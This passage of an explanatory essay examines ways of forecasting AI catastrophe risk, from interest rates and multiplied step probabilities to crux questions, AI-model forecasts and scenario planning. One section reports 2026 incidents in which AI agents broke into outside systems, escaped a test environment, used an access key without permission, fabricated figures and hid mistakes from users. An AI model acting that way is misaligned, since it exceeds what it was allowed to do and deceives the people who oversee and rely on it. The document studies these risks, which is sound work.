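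Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula treats growth as more of the same consumption, so each extra dollar matters less. But AI might create goods nobody can buy today, such as a drug that slows ageing. A dollar saved for that drug could be worth more than a dollar spent now, so people who expected the drug soon might save more, which would push interest rates down.

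Competition for wealth could raise interest rates before transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces human workers and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the main scenarios, yearly interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without the competition. If the model is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But the paper doesn't measure what investors believe, and its model covers who will own AI, not whether AI will kill anyone.

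The doom part of the argument also depends on frightened people saving less or borrowing more, but Caplan remarks that doomers don't borrow. If even the people most afraid of AI don't change their finances, a low interest rate can't show that investors are unafraid.

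## Can the large question be split into smaller ones that are settled sooner?

Bets, coherence checks and interest rates all apply to a p(doom) as a single number. A forecaster can also break it into parts, some of which will be settled within a few years. She might multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, look for an early event that would change her mind, or forecast small disasters and work up to large ones.

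### Multiplying the steps

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to get his p(doom) by 2070. Each is the probability that one step happens, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI that plans and acts on its own | 65% | 65% |
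| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Two people with different totals can use such a chain to find the step where they disagree. They can also recalculate the total when a step is settled. For example, a reader who now regards the first step as nearly certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%.

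Critics object that anybody can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty at 90% give 12%. There is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself, as long as each probability really takes the earlier steps into account, but people find this hard to do. Suppose that each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening if AI companies are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful, and that a forecaster thinks carelessness and care equally likely. Taken alone, every step has a probability of 60%, so she might calculate

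0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%

The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 26.6%

Once five steps have happened, the companies are almost certainly careless, so she was wrong to keep saying 60% and should give the sixth step about 90%.

A pessimist can use the same trick in reverse by listing six things that must go right if humanity is to survive, giving each an 80% chance, and arriving at a 74% chance of doom. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI summed up their position partly as the view that survival requires many things to go right. AI forecasters also multiply probabilities this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that gave a 7% chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, because the biology, the timetable, public adoption and the measurement would all have to work out. Whether such a list makes an outcome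 look likely or unlikely depends on which outcome the forecaster divided into steps.

### When the inputs are uncertain too

A second objection concerns forecasters who are unsure of the probabilities they multiply. If each step is still equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 30%, but the uncertainties are independent, with no common cause such as careless companies, the median risk is about 2.0%. This is the result of three high values and three low ones (0.9³ × 0.3³). The mean is still 4.7% because a few combinations give a much higher risk, including the one in 64 where all six values are high and the risk is 53%. In about two-thirds of cases, the risk is 2% or lower.

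In 2022, 42 people interested in AI risk answered a survey about a similar six-step chain, in which an AI escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. Multiplying one central figure for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. The survey's organiser then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has seen any aliens. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds corresponded to a risk of about 1.6%, which the organiser offered as the best estimate.

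The distribution is skewed, but the p(doom) it implies is the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results, roughly 15%, rather than 1.6%. The mean is the right figure because each result is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 50% or zero, the overall risk is 25%, and a person should use that figure when betting or buying insurance. A mean can mislead when the results are counts. If a coin toss had decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we were alone, so the average would be a poor guide to whether others exist.

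Drawing the answers separately also assumes that a respondent's view of one step is unrelated to her view of the next. But someone who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to stop. If so, a simulation that accounted for this link would produce more very high and very low results, and a higher mean.

The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. The 14 respondents who called themselves at least marginally expert gave about a three in four chance that humanity would be unable to correct or contain a misbehaving AI. The others put it at roughly even odds. Almost all the difference between the groups came from this question, since non-experts also thought alignment would be difficult. Explaining to non-experts why alignment is hard would therefore do little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

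### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a disputed probability. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for near-term cruxes with the 22 participants whose disagreement Karger described. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism movement and the staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

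The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they remained so far apart.

Participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions could be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

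Five per cent is a small share, partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic who raised her estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would have changed her mind a great deal but closed only about a twentieth of the gap to 20%. The invented figures below show how a single test result might affect two such people.

| | Concerned expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
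| P(doom) now | 20% | 0.12% |
| P(doom) if they find them | 26% | 1% |
| P(doom) if they do not | 11% | 0.02% |

Neither expects her own estimate to change on average, as the rule from the previous section requires (for the expert, 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11% = 20%). But the sceptic expects the expert's estimate to fall to an average of 0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 11% = 12.5%, and the expert expects the sceptic's to rise to about 0.6%. Each thinks the test will bring the other's estimate closer to her own, because they disagree about the likely result. If the test finds dangerous abilities, the gap will grow from about 20 to 25 percentage points, even though the sceptic's estimate will have risen eightfold and the expert's by less than a third.

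Few questions mattered to both groups. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI visibly trying to gain power. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations would sway them. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, a common subject of debate, was not a strong crux. One of the more informative questions was whether the participants' peers would change their minds. Participants may trust their peers to weigh evidence well, or their views may be partly social.

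The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Karger also reported that the two groups' odds for the next thousand years were close. Those odds covered extinction, a major fall in population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. So a good part of the dispute over doom by 2100 is about how fast AI will change the world. Another part comes from their starting points, since the sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes and the concerned group with the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

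Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum debated the concerned group's greater trust in arguments with several steps. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need such arguments to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of accurate forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That failure would be stronger evidence if accuracy on short-range questions were known to extend to questions about long-run risk. The tournament gives little reason to think it does, since forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

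### Which questions are worth asking?

To try to produce better cruxes, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for *Conditional Trees*. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. The interviews yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it did or did not happen.

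The researchers call a question's usefulness its "value of information". It depends on how far the answer would be expected to move a forecaster's belief, so an alarming event counts for little if it almost certainly won't happen. A simple version of the calculation uses squared changes, as in Augenblick and Rabin's test. Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 10%, and she gives a 20% chance to an event that would raise it to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 5%. The expected squared change is

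0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010

An oracle who told her whether doom will happen would move her estimate to 0% or 100%, for an expected squared change of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. By this measure, her question is worth about 11% as much as the oracle. An event that would raise her estimate to 50%, but which she thinks is only 1% likely, is worth less than 2% as much as the oracle.

McCaslin and colleagues also report their results as a share of the greatest possible value. They compared the questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. The table lists the five best questions from the interviews and the two best from the platforms.

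| Event | Origin | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
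| Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). This suggests that it is possible to write better questions, but the result rests on quick judgments by eight people about very small probabilities. The superforecasters in the study were relatively sceptical and the experts highly concerned, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the groups' different choices of question come from forecasting skill, professional training or attitudes to the risk.

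Even the best question was worth only about a sixteenth as much as the oracle, and people would have to live through a disaster to learn its answer. The disempowerment question is less grim and has a 2030 deadline. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

### Forecasts from a thousand deaths upwards

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the new project that Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, is designed to track many kinds and sizes of disaster at once. Its forecasters are four AI models that scored near the top of a general index of AI capability, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At the launch in September 2026 they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The forecasts run weekly,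 according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

AIRO's largest category is an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. It also includes forecasts of the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI at several lower levels of severity. Deaths, illness and financial losses all count towards these levels, with 100,000 deaths equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an earlier comparison of forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus, includes a Manifold question that values each death at $10 million. A purely financial loss of $1 billion therefore equals 100 deaths on the Manifold question's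 scale and about 450 on AIRO's.

The launch forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity appear below with three sets of human estimates. The first is from the institute's regular panel of AI experts, who answered in May and June 2026 and also considered a smaller AI disaster. The other two are from the 2022 tournament.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
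| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The models' figures are very close to those the tournament's AI experts gave four years earlier. The models may be repeating those figures, which are public and which they can find when they search, though the match could also be a coincidence. Kauk's study of 241 models raised the same suspicion about language models' estimates. All four AIRO models also come from two companies, so they may overlook the same things. A model that was hiding dangerous goals would also have a reason to report a low risk.

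The models' estimates also differed, ranging for 2050 from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Harford gives AIRO's figure for that year as less than 5%, so the median may have fallen after the launch. The models' estimate of the risk within 12 months was only 0.01%, so most of their 0.47% risk by 2030 falls in the later years, when the implied annual risk is about 14 times as high.

The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. When a model assumed that the best AI in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of catastrophe by 2030 was typically 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by the same factor. Astral Codex Ten explains that an ordinary conditional forecast differs from a causal one. For instance, rapid progress might go together with weak regulation, which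 could cause part of the extra danger.

### Do small harms predict large ones?

AIRO will quickly build up a record on its smaller categories, and Harford suggests that we might well learn something about larger risks from small losses. Asteroids suit this idea best. Small ones hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and both arrive in the same way, so counting small impacts helps us estimate how often to expect large ones.

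Suppose the rate of disasters that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*α*), a pattern known as a power law. A larger *α* means that big disasters are rarer compared with small ones. If a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people happens once a decade, the pattern gives these intervals for larger ones:

| *α* | At least 1,000 deaths | At least 1 million | At least 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
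| 0.5 | 10 years | 320 years | 8,900 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10,000 years | 8 million years |

The two rows match for small disasters but differ almost 900-fold for the loss of a tenth of humanity. Counting small disasters helps to estimate *α*, but slowly. With 25 of them on record and a true value of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.1. Lowering *α* by that much changes 8,900 years to 2,300, and raising it by that much changes 8,900 years to 35,000.

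Mid-sized disasters are too rare to help much. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Even at the higher rate, there would be an 86% chance of no such epidemic in a decade, so we could wait a long time to learn which figure was right.

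The method makes more sense for terrorism than for loss of control, because an attacker who uses AI to kill 50 people and one who uses it to kill 50,000 both need a model that will help them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He says a major one would probably involve either a model whose files anyone can download or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls. The first few serious attacks could show whether he is right, and whether better safeguards would have stopped them.

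A loss of control that people survive may involve a different process from one they don't survive. Small incidents usually stay small because somebody notices and switches the system off, but an AI that took over would have to defeat that response. Past successes in switching systems off therefore don't show how often this would work against a much more capable one. Unlike an asteroid, an AI with long-term plans might also avoid causing small incidents, because they would put people on their guard.

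But if AI improves gradually, some systems will probably try to escape control before they are good enough to succeed, and people will probably see failures of increasing size. Small incidents would then be a useful warning, unless capability jumps so quickly, or systems conceal their aims so well, that no medium-sized failures occur.

### What the agents of 2026 predicted

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian businesses and public bodies. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, and hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.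 The article adds that for most of the previous two years, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument.

OpenAI also disclosed smaller incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that used an exposed access key without permission to look up earnings figures in a California county. When it couldn't find them, it made some up. Other models wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users.

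Some pessimists and some optimists could have expected this. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory of alien drives, in which capable agents break rules that block their goals, and more capable agents do so more seriously. Barnett and colleagues expect new systems to fail in new ways, sometimes by cheating, and developers to notice and correct these failures. The invented figures below show how a fair-minded reader might use likelihood ratios to compare the two views. The second row assumes that the event in the first has happened.

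| What happened in 2026 | If the pessimists are right | If the optimists are right | Ratio in favour of the pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into outside systems | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| People stopped them before a major disaster | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
| Both | 64% | 47.5% | 1.35 |

A reader who started out thinking the two theories equally credible would now be about 57% confident in the pessimistic one. She could reasonably choose other figures. If she thought hundreds of breaches should have greatly surprised optimists, and so lowered the probability of those breaches under the optimistic theory from 50% to 10%, the combined ratio would be 6.7.

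Predictions made before the event are better evidence than figures chosen afterwards, and a few are on record. Barnett and colleagues mentioned reward hacking in 2025, which fits agents that cheated in a test, but the mention was too vague to score. The sceptics in the 2023 study had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions came very close to the events. It asks whether developers will have to disable or destroy an AI by 2050 after it seeks power, through actions such as hacking and infiltrating key systems. The question has a cost threshold of $5 million, and a judge would also have to decide whether agents that broke into a company during a test were seeking power or only a better score.

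Some related forecasts have deadlines around the turn of the year. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* gives a 21% chance that loss of control over AI will cause more than $100 million in damage by December, and a 42% chance that an AI system will resist shutdown by January. Whether the breaches count towards the $100 million depends on whether damage includes, for example, the victims' repair costs or the training that OpenAI suspended.

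These forecasts came from different people, so they don't show whether any particular sceptic has changed her mind as she said she would. In May and June 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed the attack in late July, the institute's expert panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The institute could run a better test by asking the same experts again and measuring how much the breaches changed their estimates.

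AI Central's opinion piece *Profitable Panic* is dismissive of the incidents. It compares news about rogue AI with news about plane crashes, which are rare and dramatic, and points out that nobody reports the times when AI systems work normally. This is a fair objection to measuring danger by the number of breaches, because how often agents break out depends on whether a few hundred breaches came from a thousand runs or a billion. It is a weaker objection to the claim that agents *can* coordinate an attack on another company, because one well-documented case is enough to establish that.

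Trends in reported incidents will also be hard to interpret because disclosure practices can change. Financial Express reports that OpenAI used to collect several cases before publishing them, and now intends to disclose incidents quickly, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour. The count may therefore rise even if the agents get no worse. It may also miss the worst incidents if models become better at hiding what they have done. To make 2027 a fairer test, an optimist and a pessimist could each state now how many serious breaches they expect per million agent runs. They could also agree on who will do the counting and how long they expect a breach to go unnoticed.

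## What can scenarios add to a single probability?

An accurate forecast can still be about the wrong thing. Harford retells a story from *Scenarios* (1996), a book by the former Shell planner Kees van der Heijden. Strategists at a large mainframe maker had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had given little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even if every figure had been right, the company would not have learned from the forecast that laptops and game consoles were coming.

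A p(doom) can fail in the same way, because someone who says 10% has not described how the disaster would unfold, what people would notice beforehand, or which futures she expects if it doesn't happen. Scenarios can fill in these details. A scenario describes a course of events to explore a possible future, and planners normally write several at once.

### How planners build a set of scenarios

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, developed the scenario method in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. No war between nuclear powers had happened, so he had no past frequencies to work from. Instead he wrote out sequences of events by which such a war might start, spread or stop, and looked for points where a government could still change course.

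Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell brought the method into business in the early 1970s. Most forecasters then expected oil to stay cheap. Wack's team asked what the governments of the main exporting countries wanted, and described a future in which they held back supply and the price jumped. In October 1973 Arab producers began an embargo, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had already discussed this possibility. The story made the method famous, but it is a single success, told largely by the people responsible for it. Nobody has counted the scenario exercises that didn't help companies prepare.

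In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack wrote that his first scenarios had failed because they only set out obvious uncertainties, which gave managers nothing to act on. His later scenarios separated what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He compared the latter to a flood on the Ganges, which people downstream can expect days ahead if they know heavy rain has fallen near the source.

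Scenario planners usually start from a decision that somebody has to make. They list the forces that could affect it and choose two that are both important and hard to predict. Two possible values for each force give four combinations. The planners write a story for each combination and list early signs that the world is moving towards it.

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discusses two uncertainties that would suit this treatment. One is takeoff, or how fast AI improves after reaching human level on key tasks. The other is diffusion, or how fast new abilities spread through the economy.

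| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | Society has years to adjust | The economy changes greatly without any sudden jump in ability |
| Rapid takeoff | AI companies hold far stronger systems than outsiders realise | Society meets superhuman systems almost as soon as they exist |

According to the review, some people find rapid takeoff with slow diffusion especially worrying because outsiders would see little until a company decided to release its systems. An official who watched only productivity and employment figures would notice the fast-diffusion worlds early but miss this one. A p(doom) averages over all four worlds, so she couldn't use it to decide what else to monitor.

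### Why many planners leave out the odds

Many scenario planners refuse to say how likely their scenarios are. A manager who reads that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan only for that one, which defeats the purpose of writing several. Some planners avoid sets of three because readers tend to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Giving the scenarios probabilities that add up to 100% would also hide the fact that they don't cover every possibility, and that any scenario detailed enough to be useful will almost certainly be wrong in some of its details.

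The RAND review takes a similar view of AI. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on the odds, even if they think such events unlikely. The review recommends choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with.

But planners who leave out probabilities still rely on them. If a precaution costs $1 million and would save $100 million in one particular scenario, it pays for itself on average only if that scenario has more than a 1% chance. Anyone who buys it but spends nothing on scenarios they consider far-fetched has compared probabilities without writing them down. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgment of its probability. Robust decision making, which looks for policies that work tolerably in every scenario, reduces the need for such comparisons, but someone still has to choose the scenarios.

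### The climate panel's forty futures

Climate scientists argued over the same question in public. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100. It declined to say which were more likely. In 2001 it projected, based partly on these scenarios, that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

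The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that an official deciding how much to spend needs to know whether warming of 5.8°C is about as likely as 3°C or far less likely. If experts give no odds, he argued, readers, who know less about the subject, will invent their own.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). Scientists can estimate frequencies for natural quantities by measuring them repeatedly, but they cannot do this for population, technology and politics in 2100, which depend on choices that people have yet to make. They thought expert odds on such choices would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

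Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon supplied odds anyway. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), they treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C. The probabilities that equal weighting produces depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC had sorted its scenarios into four families and chosen six to illustrate them. Three of the six, including the one with the heaviest use of fossil fuels, came from a single family. That fossil-fuel scenario has a probability of 1/6 if the six illustrations are weighted equally, but 1/12 if the four families are weighted equally and each family's share is split evenly among its illustrations. The cube factory described earlier raises the same problem.

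A later dispute supported Schneider's prediction about readers. In 2011 researchers published a very high emissions pathway called RCP8.5, again without a probability, and many studies later described it as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the pathway would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Readers had mistaken something close to a worst case for a forecast. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway. That match was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the high and low pathways had hardly begun to separate by 2020.

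Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point. Heavy coal use came to look unlikely partly because governments subsidised solar and wind power until they became cheap. Odds of heavy coal use stated in 2001 would largely have been odds on those decisions. Climate scientists have since partly solved this problem by giving a likely range of warming *for each scenario*. This separates how the climate responds to emissions, which they can study, from how much people will emit.

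### Odds of disaster if AI progress is slow or rapid

Forecasters can treat AI the same way by giving a probability of catastrophe for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe is defined as AI directly killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The last row repeats the panel's estimates without any assumption about progress.

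| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

To turn the figures for 2100 into one number, a person needs a probability *q* that progress will be rapid. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, her total would be

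*q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

The total is 3.6% if *q* is 20% and 7.6% if *q* is 70%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous each world would be and still publish totals that differ by about a factor of two. They can settle this disagreement at the end of 2030 rather than in 2100, because they will then know which world they are in and will both give the same probability, either 2% or 10%.

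However, the total must lie between 2% and 10%, whatever the value of *q*. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study gave 0.12% and the concerned group gave 20%, so both would have to reject the conditional figures, and they might still disagree in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, too, most of the dispute was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

The panel's own value of *q* is hard to recover. Solving the formula for each column of the table gives 24%, 25% and 38%, although rapid progress by 2030 is the same event in all three. One person with consistent probabilities who considered only these two scenarios would get the same value each time. The panel's medians don't have to fit the formula, because a different expert may give the median answer to each question, and many panellists probably expected something between slow and rapid progress.

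An earlier survey points to a lower value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario requires more than the survey's definition of AGI, which covered only non-physical work, and requires it nine years earlier.

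### Other outcomes in the two worlds

The ninth survey also covered harms that would leave nearly everyone alive. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause such an event. The experts' 62% is about 30 times the 2% they gave for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, so a headline could accurately give either number as the chance of an "AI disaster".

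Conditional estimates can also show how much of the danger people attribute to AI. In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial by themselves.

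A future can be very bad without ending in doom. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. In a single p(doom), this outcome would be grouped with excellent futures because both are survivable.

Some of the forecasts can soon be checked. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI for 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion. Reported losses could give an early but unclear sign of which scenario is unfolding. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance that 2031 losses would reach $93 billion or more, so the uncertainty within that scenario is about as large as the difference between the two medians.

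### Who decides which scenario came true?

Unlike rain or crime losses, "rapid progress" has no instrument to measure it. In an earlier survey, the institute proposed to let the panel judge how fast progress had been. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress to the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid".

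Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A vote share is a different quantity from a probability, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out. Adapting one of titotal's examples, let 90% of panellists choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 20% if it hasn't. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then predict a vote share of

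0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Conversely, someone who predicts a vote share of 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic and just gave their probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means, and using it as *q* would be unwise.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because a vote can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree about what has happened. titotal recommended also asking for the plain probability, and using other questions for scoring.

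The choice of descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. None of the scenarios described a world in which progress stalls. Bouchard suspected that these options drew respondents towards faster futures. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long question.

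Murphy added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. AI has since moved closer to what that scenario describes for programming. In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. If readers of the same description disagree about whether it fits the present, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best.

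Forecasters could avoid some of this trouble by replacing the general description with a test result. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study run with the institute, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters gave probabilities conditional on several hypothetical evaluation results. There is less room for opinion about whether an AI has reached a given score, provided the test still measures what it did when the forecasters answered.

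### *AI 2027* and its two endings

Some scenarios follow a single story in far greater detail. The best known for AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and by late 2027 has an AI that its staff suspect of working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to systems it can understand better, and humanity survives, but a small group holds enormous power.

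So much detail makes the early part of the story easy to check. The writers expected the best AI agents to score 85% on a test of repairing real software by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% that September. The writers graded their own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Progress varied widely between quantities, and AI companies' revenue, for example, was ahead of the story.

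The story places some events in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, those events would take about 46 months and arrive in early 2029. At 75%, they would take 40 months and arrive in August 2028. But a constant pace would be doubtful if the story is right, because AI speeds up AI research in it.

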